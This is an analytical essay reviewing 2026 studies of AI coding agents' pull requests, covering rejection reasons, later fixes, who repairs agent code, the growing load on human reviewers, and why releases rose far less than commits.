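Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, report that projects merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests. They then looked for the reasons behind 600 rejections. In 38% of these cases, no person had meaningfully engaged with the work. Another 23% duplicated other pull requests, 17% failed automated checks, and only 2% were rejected as incomplete.

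"Abandoned" here mostly means that reviewers never took up the work. In the opposite case, a person gives feedback and the agent's side drops the task. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports this in 3.8% of the rejected pull requests that had received human feedback.

*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers only pull requests that try to fix bugs. Of 8,106 such pull requests, projects merged 65.0% and closed 26.1% without merging, and 8.9% were still open. In a sample of 326 closed ones, another pull request had resolved the issue in 22.1% of cases, and 9.2% had expired through inactivity, nearly all of them Devin's.

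The duplicates are the closest thing in these records to work that someone else completed, but they include at least two situations. In one case from Alam and colleagues, a separate pull request with a broader aim happened to solve the same problem, and it may not have used any of the agent's work. In one from Ehsani and colleagues, a maintainer closed the agent's pull request because another had gathered all the related changes together, and that one may have reused the agent's code. Neither paper's count of duplicates distinguishes pull requests that built on the agent's work from those that started over.

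### Fixes after a merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents to see which ones needed a later fix. They counted a later pull request as a candidate if it was labelled as a fix, was merged into the same project within 30 days, and changed at least one of the same substantive files. Two researchers labelled 50 pairs by hand, and a language model then classified whether each remaining candidate repaired the earlier change. One researcher checked a sample of the model's positive classifications and found that 90% were correct.

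Of the 4,505 agent merges with a full 30 days of follow-up, 22.9% had a candidate fix and 4.5% had a verified one. Over a shorter period shared by agent and human merges, 3.7% of agent merges (74 of 2,012) needed a verified fix, compared with 2.3% of human merges (95 of 4,063).

Projects differ in how often they fix anything, so the researchers compared agents and people within each project. In project i, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the numbers of agent merges with and without a fix, cᵢ and dᵢ the same numbers for people, and nᵢ the total. The combined odds ratio is

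Σ(aᵢdᵢ/nᵢ) / Σ(bᵢcᵢ/nᵢ), summed over projects.

The result is 1.62, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The pooled counts give 1.59, so matching by project made little difference here. Such matching can matter a great deal, though. Milanese and colleagues found that agent-supported and human pull requests changed tests almost equally often overall (60.1% and 59.4%), but among pull requests of equal size in the same project, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high for the agent-supported ones. The comparison of later fixes does not adjust for the size or type of the task, so agents may write worse code, or they may get tasks that more often need later fixes.

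#### Who wrote the fixes

Of the 263 verified fixes to agents' work, the original agent opened 69.6%, people opened 27.4%, and other agents opened 3.0%. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to human work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that agents largely finish their own work.

The figure shows that agents often do the later repair work, but not that they are the best at finishing what they started. "The same agent" means the same product, such as Copilot, not the same session with a memory of the earlier work. A person may have found the fault, diagnosed it and told the agent what to change. The pool of possible fixes includes agents' pull requests up to 30 July 2025 but people's only up to 28 June, so it probably misses some human fixes to code merged in June. In a project where Copilot writes most of the code, it will also write most of the fixes, regardless of who would do them best.

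#### Why little at merge time predicted a fix

The researchers compared merges with and without a later fix on four measures: time under review, number of commits, amount of code changed after the first submission, and number of review items. Across all projects, the differences were small or negligible. All four measures describe how people and agents handled the work, not what the code does. A quick approval may mean the change was simple or that nobody read it carefully, and ten commits may be normal in one project but a sign of trouble in another.

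When the researchers gave each project its own baseline and adjusted for the number of files, three of the four measures did predict a later fix. The odds of a fix were 6.1 times as high with ten times as many commits, 2.4 times as high with ten times as many review items, and 1.3 times as high with ten times as much code changed after the first submission. Time under review had no significant effect. On the scale the researchers used, going from one commit to three multiplies the odds by about 1.7, which would raise a 4.5% risk to about 7.5%. A long series of commits could mean that early mistakes made the later work harder, as in the experiments where agents built on their own flawed edits, but it could also mean that the task was difficult.

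### Links between pull requests

Pull requests sometimes mention earlier ones, and these mentions also show who returns to agents' work. Khemissi, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix*, found that 4.2% of the 33,596 pull requests had been mentioned this way, 2,010 times in all. They read all 88 mentions by agents and a sample of 125 by people. People were mostly building on the agent's work or giving context (59%), while agents were mostly correcting, reverting or retiring something (68%). In 84 of the 88 cases, the agent was referring to its own earlier work.

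The counts don't support the division of labour that the title suggests. People made 1,922 of the mentions, and 41% of those sampled were corrective. If the sample were representative, people would account for nearly 800 corrective mentions and agents for about 60. This is only a rough estimate, because the sample takes 25 mentions for each agent regardless of how common they are, but it puts agents' share far below the 69.6% of fixes that came from the same agent.

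Agents may fix their own work without linking to it, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did not require a link. The label "human" is also imprecise, because Khemissi and colleagues report that people had AI assistance with about half of their mentions. Their paper gives the share as 56.6% in one place and 43.4% in another.

### More code, less review and few extra releases

If agents start work faster than people can check and finish it, unfinished work should pile up or get less attention. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technical chief asked staff to use AI to double their merged pull requests. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled.

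The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, with no more rounds of revision, as one would expect if reviewers were busy.

This is good evidence that human review did not keep pace at this company. The company let work bypass the reviewers and most of it was still merged, so this is not evidence that the shortage held back merging. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones did not rise either. Perhaps much of the lost review had been finding few problems, or perhaps the harm from losing it takes longer to appear than a reversal does.

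The company may also be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that the human review rate for pull requests without signs of AI stayed near 80%. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor.

#### From code to releases

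Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed software through to release, when a project publishes a numbered version for others to use. They compared more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Across three generations of tools, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared but their total use did not grow.

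Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with effort at the current stage. If output at one stage grows by a factor G and that effort stays fixed, output at the next grows by

[θG^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight on the earlier stage's output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace effort at the current stage. The paper fits both to the effects of autocomplete, which only helps with writing code, and gets θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, so G is 3.28, and the formula predicts 54% more files changed, compared with a measured increase of 51%. After four more stages, it predicts 9% more releases, compared with a measured 10%. With these values, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%.

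The model fits closely, but it has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match, and nobody measured the human effort it holds fixed. The same pattern could also appear if AI adds many lines of little value, or if projects publish a version every month regardless of how much code they have.

The 180% and 30% figures also cover different developers. Each is a sum of effects from separate groups, and the release estimates include only people who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, so they leave out anyone whom AI helped publish a first release. The later gain came mainly from Claude Code users, whose releases rose by 29%, while GitHub's interactive agent and Codex had effects close to zero.

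The evidence therefore supports the explanation that review became thinner at one company because there was too little capacity to finish work. The same shortage is only a possible explanation for the small growth in releases. Adding reviewers to randomly chosen projects and measuring whether releases increase would be a stronger test.

### Comparing the records with the experiments

Reviewers' load doubled, which fits OpenAI's finding, in its comparison of models and professionals, that checking takes much of the time when a person finishes a model's work. The duplicates are consistent with the coding experiments in which a strong model did better by starting over. But the repositories rarely show whether the second author had read the first attempt, so we can't tell from them whether an earlier agent's record helps or misleads whoever comes next.

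Code repositories also cannot show that a piece of unfinished work suits one finisher better than another, because people choose what to take over. Suppose half of all stalled pull requests need a small correction and half need a redesign. If people take the corrections and finish 90% of them, and agents get the redesigns and finish 40%, people look like much better finishers. The figures might be reversed if the two groups had swapped tasks.

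Developers who give up on an agent's work before submitting it leave no public trace, so the records understate failed handoffs. The unmerged pull requests that survive could still supply starting points for an experiment. Researchers could restore the project as it stood, give copies of the same unfinished branch to several agents and programmers, and have each of them start from the original code as well. They would have to save the branches early, because 38 of the 600 rejected pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues sampled were inaccessible by the time the team tried to review them.
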